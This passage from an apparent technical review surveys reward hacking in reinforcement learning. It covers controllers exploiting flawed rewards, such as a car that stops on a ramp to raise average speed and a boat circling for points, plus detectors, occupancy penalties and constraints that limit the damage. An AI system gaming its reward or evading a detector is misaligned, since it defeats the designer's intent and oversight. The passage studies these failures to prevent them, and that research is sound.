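*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, November 2026) removes the given task as well. Its system trains policies only on rewards that a language model invents, and it searches for a varied collection of behaviours instead of one best policy.

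Habitats tests every policy on every reward in its population. It keeps a reward only if the policy trained on that reward scores higher on it than random behaviour and every other policy. This removes rewards that are too hard to learn and rewards that another policy already satisfies better. One language model then uses the table of scores to select the kinds of behaviour to try next, and a second writes the reward code.

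In simulations of a cart-pole, a hopper, a cheetah and a card table, the final policies were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the planning model. The cheetah learned to crawl, jump on the spot and gallop backwards. The backward gallop would count as a failure under a native reward for forward speed.

Bolouri and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours were useful for tasks chosen in advance but hidden from the search. On ten card tasks, they trained a controller to switch between 15 of the finished policies. After 10,000 episodes, it won 62% of comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. The 10,000 episodes exclude the training needed to build the collection, so the saving depends on reusing it for many tasks. A person also still has to supply a score for each new task.

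## What happens when a capable controller optimises a misspecified reward?

Training on a misspecified reward often raises the native score at first. But as the controller gets more capable, the native score can fall, sometimes abruptly, while the surrogate return keeps rising or stays level. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained controllers of varying ability on nine deliberately flawed rewards. Several later studies reuse their environments.

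### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues used four environments:

- **Traffic.** The controller sets the acceleration of a few cars on a simulated highway. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic.** Each day, the controller raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing in a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. It sees test results but not the true number of infections.
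- **Glucose.** Every five minutes, the controller chooses an insulin dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.
- **Riverraid.** In this Atari game, the controller flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies.

They sorted the flaws into three kinds and illustrated each with traffic. A reward has the wrong weights if it covers the right quantities but misjudges their importance, for example by penalising acceleration too little when acceleration causes emissions. It has the wrong concept if it uses a different quantity for the same goal, such as average speed instead of average commute time. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right thing in too small an area, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways and may push congestion onto local streets.

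For each surrogate, Pan and colleagues trained policy networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored every policy on the native reward.

| Environment | Flaw in the surrogate | Kind | Did the native return fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
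| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of expected cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |
| Riverraid | Penalises movement too little | Weights | No |
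| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No |

Five of the nine surrogates led to lower native returns as the network grew. In four of these, the return dropped sharply at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They chose the flaws, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary hand-written rewards fail.

### The car that stops on the ramp

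The clearest abrupt drop happened where a ramp joins a highway. The native reward penalises commute time, while the surrogate rewards average speed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a version in which the other two terms, for acceleration and the gap between cars, are the same in both rewards.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, so letting the highway traffic drive freely raised the average speed even though the ramp cars were not moving.

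Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 and the average speed is 500/21, or 23.8. Stopping therefore earns more surrogate reward, as it would whenever there are more than four cars on the highway. Over one kilometre, each highway car saves 10 seconds, for a total of 200. Once the ramp car has waited more than 200 seconds, total commute time is higher than if it had merged, and it keeps rising as the car waits.

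A designer who tested only small networks would have seen nothing wrong, because those networks had not learned the policy that exploited the surrogate, even though the surrogate was just as flawed. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from the trend in smaller controllers is not enough to predict such failures.

### Political cost and insulin cost

The pandemic controller's failure is more debatable. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This scores worse on the native reward, which includes a political cost for imposing restrictions before the public can see signs of an outbreak. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, the missing political term has the same weight as the infection term. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger networks' policy.

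Whether the glucose result counts as a failure also depends on whose goal the native reward represents. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit is worth about 4,200 units. By this measure, the larger networks' treatment cost more than it saved. A patient who could not afford the insulin might call this a failure, while a doctor might not.

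### Longer training, finer actions and better observations

Network size is only a rough measure of ability, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other factors, including training time. In Riverraid, they trained for longer on a reward that penalised jerky movement too little. The surrogate and native returns rose together at first, and then the native return fell. Larger networks had not caused a fall with this kind of flaw, so a surrogate that looks safe when one aspect of ability increases may fail when another increases.

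In the traffic simulation, each acceleration was rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, and the step was then made smaller to give the controller finer control. In the pandemic simulation, the testing rate was increased to give the controller better information about infections. In both cases, the surrogate return stayed about the same while the native return fell, although only slightly in the pandemic simulation. A designer who tracked only the surrogate return would have missed the fall.

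More capable controllers did not always do worse on the native reward. When the Riverraid surrogate rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting, larger networks dodged better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which earned points in the game's own score. Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the simulation continues, which earned them a high surrogate return without flying.

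### Why a positive correlation did not prevent failure

Surrogates that fail this badly can still correlate strongly with the native reward. Pan and colleagues ran policies 30 times each and calculated the correlation between surrogate and native returns, comparing a policy from the first 1% of training with the one that later earned the highest surrogate return. The correlation was usually lower for the later policy, but it was still strongly positive in most cases, including some where the native return had fallen. Among the environments they tested, only the merge with the average-speed reward had a negative correlation. Surrogates with very high correlations caused no failures.

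The correlation between surrogate and native returns across runs of one policy describes how those runs differ, not how the returns change when training replaces the policy. For example, suppose policy A's runs earn surrogate returns of 1, 2 and 3 and native returns of 5, 6 and 7, while policy B's runs earn surrogate returns of 4, 5 and 6 and native returns of 1, 2 and 3. The two returns are perfectly correlated within each policy, but switching from A to B raises the average surrogate return from 2 to 5 and cuts the average native return from 6 to 2.

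*Correlated Proxies* explains the traffic failure in a similar way. In ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable surrogate. But human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data from ordinary driving contain little evidence of how the two rewards compare when a car does. Optimising the surrogate leads the controller to this kind of rare state.

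The same work repeated the experiment in three of the environments and compared the results with a base policy, which for traffic was a model of human driving. The table gives the median native return over five training runs. Higher (less negative) returns are better.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the surrogate | Trained on the native reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
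| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

In all three environments, training on the surrogate gave a much worse result than not training at all. For glucose, *Correlated Proxies* reversed Pan and colleagues' roles for the two rewards, making patient health the native reward and using a surrogate that prioritises saving money on insulin. The trained controller gave too little insulin, and the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

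These results confirm that the failures are reproducible, but they come from the same simulators and mostly the same flaws. Recent methods for limiting the damage, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, also use these environments. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) that a surrogate can lead to very poor behaviour even if correcting its value for only a few transitions would fix it. The "Mirage" reward in the maze experiment had this kind of flaw.

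### Detecting bad policies by comparison with a trusted one

If the native reward is rarely available, a designer needs another way to notice that a policy has gone wrong. Pan and colleagues proposed comparing the policy with a trusted one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not optimal. Their trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks. In the merge with the average-speed reward, the trusted policy had a single hidden layer of four units.

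The detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, calculate how differently the two policies would act in the current state. Two detectors average this difference over the run, one using the Jensen-Shannon formula and the other the Hellinger formula. The third uses the range of the Hellinger distance over the run.

One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic based on its native return, and they left out ambiguous cases. The table shows how often a detector scored a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%.

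| Task and flaw | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, concept | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, concept | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the task where the car stops on the ramp, the two detectors based on averages were little better than guessing. The detector based on the range did much better on that task and on the pandemic task, but a designer would not know in advance which detector to trust.

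Pan and colleagues also report F-1 scores, which combine the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that are flagged. Some of these scores are misleadingly high. All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task, but a detector that flagged all ten policies would score the same, because seven were problematic.

Detectors that compare a controller's actions with those of a trusted policy can miss small differences that add up. The glucose controller in *Correlated Proxies* can choose doses only slightly below those of the base policy and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Such detectors can also flag a policy that acts differently because it is better. If designers use a detector's score in training, the controller may learn to evade the detector, so Pan and colleagues call for detectors that can withstand this.

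### Why the native return can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Like the proof about hackable rewards, the explanation uses occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. In a finite environment, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward has one direction of steepest increase through this solid.

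Training on the surrogate moves the policy roughly in the surrogate's direction. If the angle between the surrogate and native directions is less than 90 degrees, the native return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can't go further in that direction. It then moves along the face in whichever direction still increases the surrogate return, and this may lower the native return.

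Suppose a warehouse robot can move a light parcel, move a heavy one or wait. The surrogate reward is 2 for moving a light parcel and 1 for moving a heavy one. The native reward is 1 for a light parcel and 3 for a heavy one. Both rewards are 0 for waiting. The robot starts by choosing each action a third of the time.

| Stage of training | Light | Heavy | Wait | Surrogate return per step | Native return per step |
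|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| No waiting left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Surrogate maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the robot can raise the surrogate reward fastest by taking light parcels instead of waiting, which also raises the native reward. Once it no longer waits at all, it can earn more surrogate reward only by giving up heavy parcels, and the native return falls below its starting value.

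In larger environments, training can reach many faces in turn, and each change of direction may start a decline. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent, the gain in surrogate return per unit of change never increases from one stretch to the next. The later stretches are therefore the most likely to lower the native return. A smaller angle between the rewards makes a decline less likely.

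They looked for this pattern in small gridworlds, random environments and decision trees, using randomly generated rewards and 30,400 combinations of settings. The native return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the combinations. Declines tended to be larger when the surrogate and native rewards were further apart and, to a lesser extent, when the discount factor was higher. The number of states made no significant difference.

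The theory covers finite environments and training methods that approximate steepest ascent. It shows that native return can fall without a bug or an unusual environment, but it does not directly explain why a larger network suddenly stops a car on a ramp.

### When to stop training

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping before the native return can fall. The designer chooses an angle θ that is at least as large as the true angle between the two rewards. Training should stop as soon as

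(gain in surrogate return) / (change in occupancy measure) < sin θ × ‖MR₁‖

R₁ is the surrogate, and M removes the part of it that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential-based shaping. ‖MR₁‖ is the size of what remains. If the gain is below this limit, some native reward within the angle θ would fall on the next step.

In the warehouse, ‖MR₁‖ is 1.41. The gain per unit of change is 1.41 while the robot replaces waiting and 0.71 while it replaces heavy parcels. The true angle is about 71 degrees, which gives a limit of 1.34. Training therefore stops when no waiting is left, which is the best point. If the designer wrongly believed the angle was at most 20 degrees, the limit would be 0.48, training would continue to the end, and the native return would fall to 1.

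The rule is conservative because it accounts for every native reward within the angle. If the native reward gave 3 for a light parcel and 1 for a heavy one, a designer who allowed for 71 degrees would still stop at the same point, and the robot would receive 2.33 per step instead of a possible 3.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but often lost a lot of native return. The average loss was about 10% in the random environments, 20% in the trees and 44% in a gridworld with a cliff. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were close. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. In a large control task, the designer would also need some way to bound the angle and would have to estimate the occupancy measure from sample runs, which can take substantial resources and give noisy results.

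### A humanoid with a twisted waist

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk with PPO. When the reward no longer penalised waist rotation, the robot walked with its waist twisted to its 45-degree limit on every step. The surrogate reward was misspecified relative to the intended behaviour, but the resulting policy had better logged statistics than the corrected one, with an average reward of 27.4 instead of 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases instead of 5.3%.

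Bora's explanation resembles the geometric one. If no reward term covers a joint, any slight advantage in turning it one way keeps pushing it until it reaches its limit.

The robot also crept forward when commanded to stand still. Its reward for matching the commanded speed was exp(−v²/0.25), where v is the error in metres per second. This formula is almost flat near zero, so the robot still received 0.85 of a possible 1 when drifting at 0.2 metres per second. Any small benefit from moving, such as easier balance, could outweigh the lost reward. Adding a penalty of 1.5 times the speed, only for commands to stand still, cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. Bora studied only one robot design and did not vary the controller's ability systematically, so these results show how ordinary omissions distort behaviour but not how the distortion grows with ability.

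### A worse policy or a disastrous one

A creeping humanoid is a nuisance, while an insulin pump that underdoses can kill. A fall in native return does not distinguish between the two. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two reference points. The baseline value B is what the designer would get if nobody deployed the controller. The orthogonal value O is what the designer would get if the world followed a very simple random course unrelated to anyone's preferences. A controller with value V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

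V ≤ B − η(B − O)

Any value below the baseline B is harmful, and η is the fraction of the difference between B and the orthogonal value O that the controller loses. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but its η is tiny. In a gridworld example where B is 7.8 and O is 0, a controller with a value of 7 is 0.1-catastrophic and one with a value of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

Some outcomes are worse than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city. Replacing every block with a random one would destroy the city, a catastrophe for the player. If the player is terrified of spiders, a city of giant spider-shaped buildings would be even worse, but only an agent that set out to upset the player would be likely to build one.

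A comparison with a single base policy cannot provide such a scale. In the traffic results above, −57,380 is about 25 times −2,280, but adding a constant to every return would change that ratio without changing any behaviour. The stopped car does harm but leaves most of what people value about the highway intact. By contrast, a random blood chemistry would almost certainly be fatal, so if the designer's reward covers only the patient's life, an insulin pump that kills the patient has a value close to 0.

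An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, notes that most reported cases of reward hacking are benign. It gives theoretical conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe and disaster comes from an agent that pursues the wrong objective very competently. A humanoid with an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, whatever its reward. Under those conditions, limiting the agent's ability by the right amount avoids disaster and still produces something useful, as stopping early does in the warehouse.

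## What limits the harm when the training reward is known to be imperfect?

A designer who knows that a training reward is imperfect can still use it with safeguards. The designer can keep the controller close to behaviour that people already accept, train it for many possible rewards, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, or forbid some outcomes. Each safeguard has prevented failures in experiments or could prevent known ones, but each depends on information that the designer may not have.

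### Staying close to a base policy

The car that stops on the ramp exploits a situation that human drivers almost never create. *Correlated Proxies* builds on this observation to define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a model of human driving. A surrogate is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the native reward, calculated over the base policy's steps, is above 0. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a surrogate earns a lower native return than the base policy.

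This definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches. It also excludes rewards that were never reasonable. For example, training on the negative of the native reward produces terrible behaviour but doesn't count as reward hacking.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the native return:

(native gain)/σ_N ≥ (1/r) × [(surrogate gain)/σ_S − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

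Both gains are relative to the base policy, and returns are discounted averages per step. σ_N and σ_S are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the base policy's steps. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the squared change in the share of time spent on each pair divided by the base policy's share.

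Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the surrogate return by one standard deviation. If the divergence is 1, the native return must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the native return may have fallen. The bound guarantees an improvement only when the divergence is below about 2.8. This surrogate gain requires a divergence of at least 1, so the largest improvement the bound can guarantee is 0.5 standard deviations. With r = 0.3, the largest is 0.15.

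The divergence comes mostly from states that the base policy rarely visits. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in some state, a new policy that spends 2% of its time there adds 0.01 to the divergence, while one that spends 20% adds 3.6. Entering a state that the base policy never visits makes the divergence infinite.

The theorem suggests training on the surrogate return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_S√(1 − r²). The χ² divergence has no simple formula in a large environment, so *Correlated Proxies* estimates it with a second neural network, a classifier trained to distinguish the new policy's steps from the base policy's. Steps that the classifier assigns to the new policy with high probability receive a lower training reward. PPO then updates the policy, and the process repeats.

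### Why a penalty on actions is not enough

A simpler method penalises the policy for choosing different actions from the base policy in the same states. This penalty is standard when training language models on human preferences. If a model gives one answer per prompt, the two penalties are equivalent, because its answer does not affect the next prompt. In control, each action affects later states, so the effects of small changes can accumulate, as they did with the slightly low insulin doses.

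*Correlated Proxies* proves that a penalty on actions cannot guarantee an improvement. In its counterexample, a controller can leave a good state for a bad one but can never return. The base policy leaves with probability 1% per step, and the new policy with probability 2%. With γ = 0.99, this small change cuts the good state's share of discounted time from a half to a third.

The surrogate ranks these two states in the wrong order. It agrees with the native reward the other 90% of the time, so r is still 0.8. The surrogate return rises by 0.033 and the native return falls by the same amount. A typical penalty on actions, the KL divergence with a weight of 1, would be only about 0.0001. The penalty on the occupancy measure is about 0.064, which outweighs the surrogate gain. A heavier penalty on actions would work in this environment, but for any weight the designer fixes in advance, there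 is another environment where it fails.

### How well the occupancy penalty worked

*Correlated Proxies* tested both penalties on the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, and on a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The gridworld's surrogate also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered. The table shows the median native return over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence.

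| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.35 |
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Surrogate with penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Surrogate with occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Native reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented the collapse in every task, and the policies trained with it always outperformed the base policy. In traffic and glucose, they achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the native reward. The glucose surrogate is again the one that saves money on insulin but worsens health.

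In the pandemic task, the penalty achieved only 11% of the possible improvement. The base policy there imitated a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies, and much better policies may behave quite differently. In the tomato task, the base policy was trained on the native reward and then had 10% random actions added. A designer who could train such a policy would not need the surrogate, so the tomato result looks better than it should.

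The experimenters also used the native return to choose the strength of the penalty, and the results depended heavily on that choice. In traffic, a quarter of the best strength gave −54.4, almost as bad as no penalty. Half the best strength gave a good median, but the results varied so much between runs that at least one must have failed badly. Too strong a penalty also did harm in the glucose task, where five times the best strength gave −113, well below the base policy's −72.6. In theory, a very strong penalty should preserve the base policy, so this failure probably comes from the training method.

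The formula for λ offers limited help. In traffic, glucose and the tomato gridworld, the best λ was about a fifth of σ_S, and the formula gives that value only when r is 0.98. A designer without access to the native reward could start from a fifth of σ_S, but the evidence for that choice comes from only these three tasks.

The method also needs an acceptable base policy. Traffic engineers have models of human drivers and doctors have standard insulin controllers, but the designer of a new humanoid robot may have no gait good enough to stay close to.

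### Training for the worst plausible reward

With the occupancy penalty, the policy trains on one surrogate and is limited in how far it can move. Liu and colleagues instead consider every native reward that has a correlation of r with the surrogate under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever is worst for it.

This worst case has an exact formula. With g for the surrogate gain in standard deviations, the native gain is at least

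r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For r = 0.8, g = 1 and a divergence of 1, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5. With a divergence of 4, it gives −0.24 instead of −0.25. Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, so the new one guarantees larger gains but doesn't guarantee an improvement in any additional cases.

Liu and colleagues also found a practical fault in the earlier method, whose classifier had too little training and so missed some steps that the base policy would never take. They therefore also tested the occupancy penalty with a better-trained classifier. Another version of their own method considers only native rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and the gap between cars. The table gives native returns, with glucose in thousands. The traffic scale differs from the previous table's.

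| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |
| Occupancy penalty | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 |
| Occupancy penalty, better classifier | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 |
| Worst-case training, weighted sums | −675 | −9.90 | not tested |

In this comparison, the policy trained with the original occupancy penalty did worse than the base policy in the pandemic task. Training the classifier better fixed this, and general worst-case training then improved results by almost nothing except in the traffic task. Restricting the possible rewards to weighted sums helped more.

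Worst-case training has a much larger advantage under the worst reward than under the native one. On a scale where the base policy scores 0, worst-case training had a worst-case score of −268 in traffic, compared with about −19,600 for the original occupancy penalty. How much this matters depends on whether anyone could plausibly want the worst reward, which, without further restrictions, can impose enormous penalties on rare situations for no practical reason.

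Restricting the worst-case reward to a weighted sum of features keeps it realistic and makes it easier to interpret. In the traffic task, this reward put most of its weight on the gap between cars, which shows the designer where the policy is vulnerable. But the designer has to list the right features. When Liu and colleagues added features that only the native reward uses, the weighted-sum version's worst-case score fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in the traffic task and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic task.

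### Choosing the correlation

Worst-case training still needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the policy with the best worst-case score, which doesn't require the native reward. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose, and all three policies beat the base policy.

Most of the other values of r would have done harm. In traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 beat the base policy's −1,004, and the other seven scored between −1,034 and −1,428. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when r is unknown, because 0.3 to 0.4 worked well in traffic and the tomato gridworld. Their results for the other two tasks are evidence against this, since with r = 0.4 the pandemic policy scored −19.2 and the glucose policy −113.5, both well below the base policy.

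A designer who can obtain the native reward for a sample of the base policy's steps can estimate r directly. If 100 independent steps show a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.79. A cautious designer can train with the lower figure. Consecutive steps of a run are rarely independent, so the sample needs to cover many runs.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach lowers the value of actions whose reward seems unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

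μ/(1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average estimated return from five learned value tables, and σ_m is the disagreement between them. The term σ_h is the disagreement between three simulated people who rate the reward. The weights λ, α and β set how much the uncertainty lowers an action's score. If all three weights are 1, an action with an estimated return of 8 and a total uncertainty of 3 scores 2. An action with an estimated return of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 3.3, so the controller prefers it.

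The formula works as intended only when returns are positive. An action with an estimated return of −10 and an uncertainty of 1 scores −5, so the formula favours it over an action with a return of −6 and no uncertainty. Many control rewards consist entirely of penalties, so a designer would have to shift them to make the returns positive before using the formula.

Singha tested the method in a 10×10 gridworld where reaching the goal earns 10 points and each visit to one of three traps earns 4. Over the last 100 episodes, the method's agent visited traps 274 times, 93.6% fewer than DQN's roughly 4,290. Its average reward was 1.23, while DQN's was 165.87. Singha describes the low reward as intentional, because points from the traps make up most of DQN's total.

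But avoiding traps doesn't show that the agent reached the goal. Its trap visits alone were worth about 11 points per episode, so it must have lost nearly 10 points over the rest of each episode. An agent that regularly collected 10 points at the goal would probably have done better than that.

The method assumes that the surrogate is most wrong where the estimates or the raters disagree. This is reasonable for a reward learned from patchy data, but many hand-written rewards are wrong even where there is no uncertainty. In the traffic task, a simulator measures average speed exactly, and a well-trained set of estimates would agree that stopping on the ramp raises it. Raters would not help if they judged only the speed, just as Singha's simulated raters give only noisy readings of the surrogate. The designer needs raters who judge the intended behaviour and disagree when the surrogate departs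 from it.

### Inverse reward design

Inverse reward design bases its uncertainty about the intended reward on the conditions in which the designer wrote the training reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the written reward tends to produce good behaviour in the training environment but is poor evidence about anything else.

Their rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells that a robot crosses. If w̃ stands for the written weights and w for a possible set of true weights, the probability of w is

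P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃)/Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. φ̃ contains the robot's average feature counts when it follows the written reward in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were true. β measures how reliable the designer is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so a w that makes every behaviour look good gains no advantage.

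Suppose a training map has two routes to a target, one across 5 cells of grass and the other across 8 cells of dirt. Each dirt cell subtracts 1 point, and each grass cell subtracts either 1 or 3, with both values equally likely. The designer writes a reward that makes the robot take the dirt route. That would be an unlikely mistake if the grass penalty were 1, because the dirt route would be 3 points worse. If the penalty were 3, the dirt route would be 7 points better. With β = 1, and equal numbers of possible rewards leading to each route, the probability that the grass penalty is 3 rises from 50% to about 95%.

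The training map contains no lava, so the robot learns nothing about what lava is worth. If −10, 0 and 10 points were equally likely values for a lava cell beforehand, they remain equally likely afterwards. This holds even if the written reward gives lava a weight of 0, because any other weight would have led to the same behaviour in training.

On a new map, the robot can cross either 3 cells of lava or 8 cells of dirt. Averaged over the plausible weights, the lava route has a reward of 0 and the dirt route −8, so a robot that maximises the average would drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible weights. This lowers the lava route's reward to −30, so the robot takes the dirt.

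The tests used random maps that contained lava only after training. The robot that used the inference entered lava less often than one that optimized the written reward literally. It also did better when two sensors agreed during training but gave conflicting readings for lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers describing each cell, and still avoided lava more often. The task became harder for every method when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

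Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards, which would take a lot of computation for a humanoid. It also requires the true reward to be close to a weighted sum of the available features.

The assumption about the designer can also fail. For example, inverse reward design would treat participant P25's reward in the Hungry-Thirsty study as evidence that P25 wanted the agent to drink forever. A designer should watch the trained controller and confirm that it behaves well in the training environment before relying on the inference.

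### Writing rewards for several environments

One environment often leaves important reward weights undetermined, but a single reward becomes harder to write as more environments are added. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) have the designer write a separate reward for each environment, which has to work only there. Their method then infers one true reward that explains them all. In user studies with a gridworld and a robot arm, this approach was faster and easier than writing one reward for all the environments together, and it led to better solutions. It worked best when each environment involved only part of the problem.

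The designer still has to think of the right environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the program search for environments that are likely to expose errors in the current reward and show them to the designer during development. In the lava example, a map with a lava shortcut would be useful because the possible rewards differ most on it. In a simplified driving task, this method improved the car's behaviour in held-out environments more quickly. But the program can propose only environments that its simulator can generate, so a simulator without lava would never reveal the problem.

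### Hard constraints

A designer who knows which outcomes are unacceptable can forbid them directly. In constrained reinforcement learning, the controller maximises the surrogate return while keeping a separate cost below a limit. For the insulin controller, the cost could be the share of time the patient's glucose is outside the healthy range, with a limit of 5%.

A common way to enforce such a limit is to subtract the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight that changes during training. The designer sets the limit, and training adjusts the weight, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. This avoids the problem with the fixed speeding penalty, under which driving slightly too fast always increased the total reward.

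Most of these methods limit an average, which can hide serious failures. An insulin controller could meet the 5% limit even if it left glucose out of range for one whole day in every 20. Where a single violation is unacceptable, a separate safety monitor can block dangerous actions as they happen, but it has to predict which actions are dangerous.

Constraints also have to cover the right outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* objects that they move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. Singha points out that a controller can satisfy every constraint and still exploit the reward. In the gridworld with traps, the constrained method CPO visited traps about 4,300 times, as often as DQN. A constraint doesn't directly limit trap visits unless it counts them.

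In the traffic task, a limit on how long any car may wait would rule out stopping on the ramp indefinitely. Someone who has seen that failure can easily write this constraint, but a designer who expects average speed to reflect commute times may not think of it.

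## Does a high native score show the behaviour the designer wanted?

A high native score shows that a controller did well on whatever the native reward measures. People design native rewards too, and a native reward can omit the same things as a surrogate. Even if the two rewards agree perfectly, a controller trained on the surrogate can therefore still behave in ways the designer did not want.

### The boat that never finished the race

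The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

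The agent they trained on this score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It turned in a large circle and hit the targets each time they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. It could not have scored as much by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, much like the bonus that led the bicycle to ride in circles. This explains why circling earned a high score. Potential-based shaping would have helped only if another reward had already specified the goal, but the game's score did not directly reward progress. The training reward and the benchmark score were also identical, so the EPIC distance between them was 0.

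### What two raters saw in 257 clips

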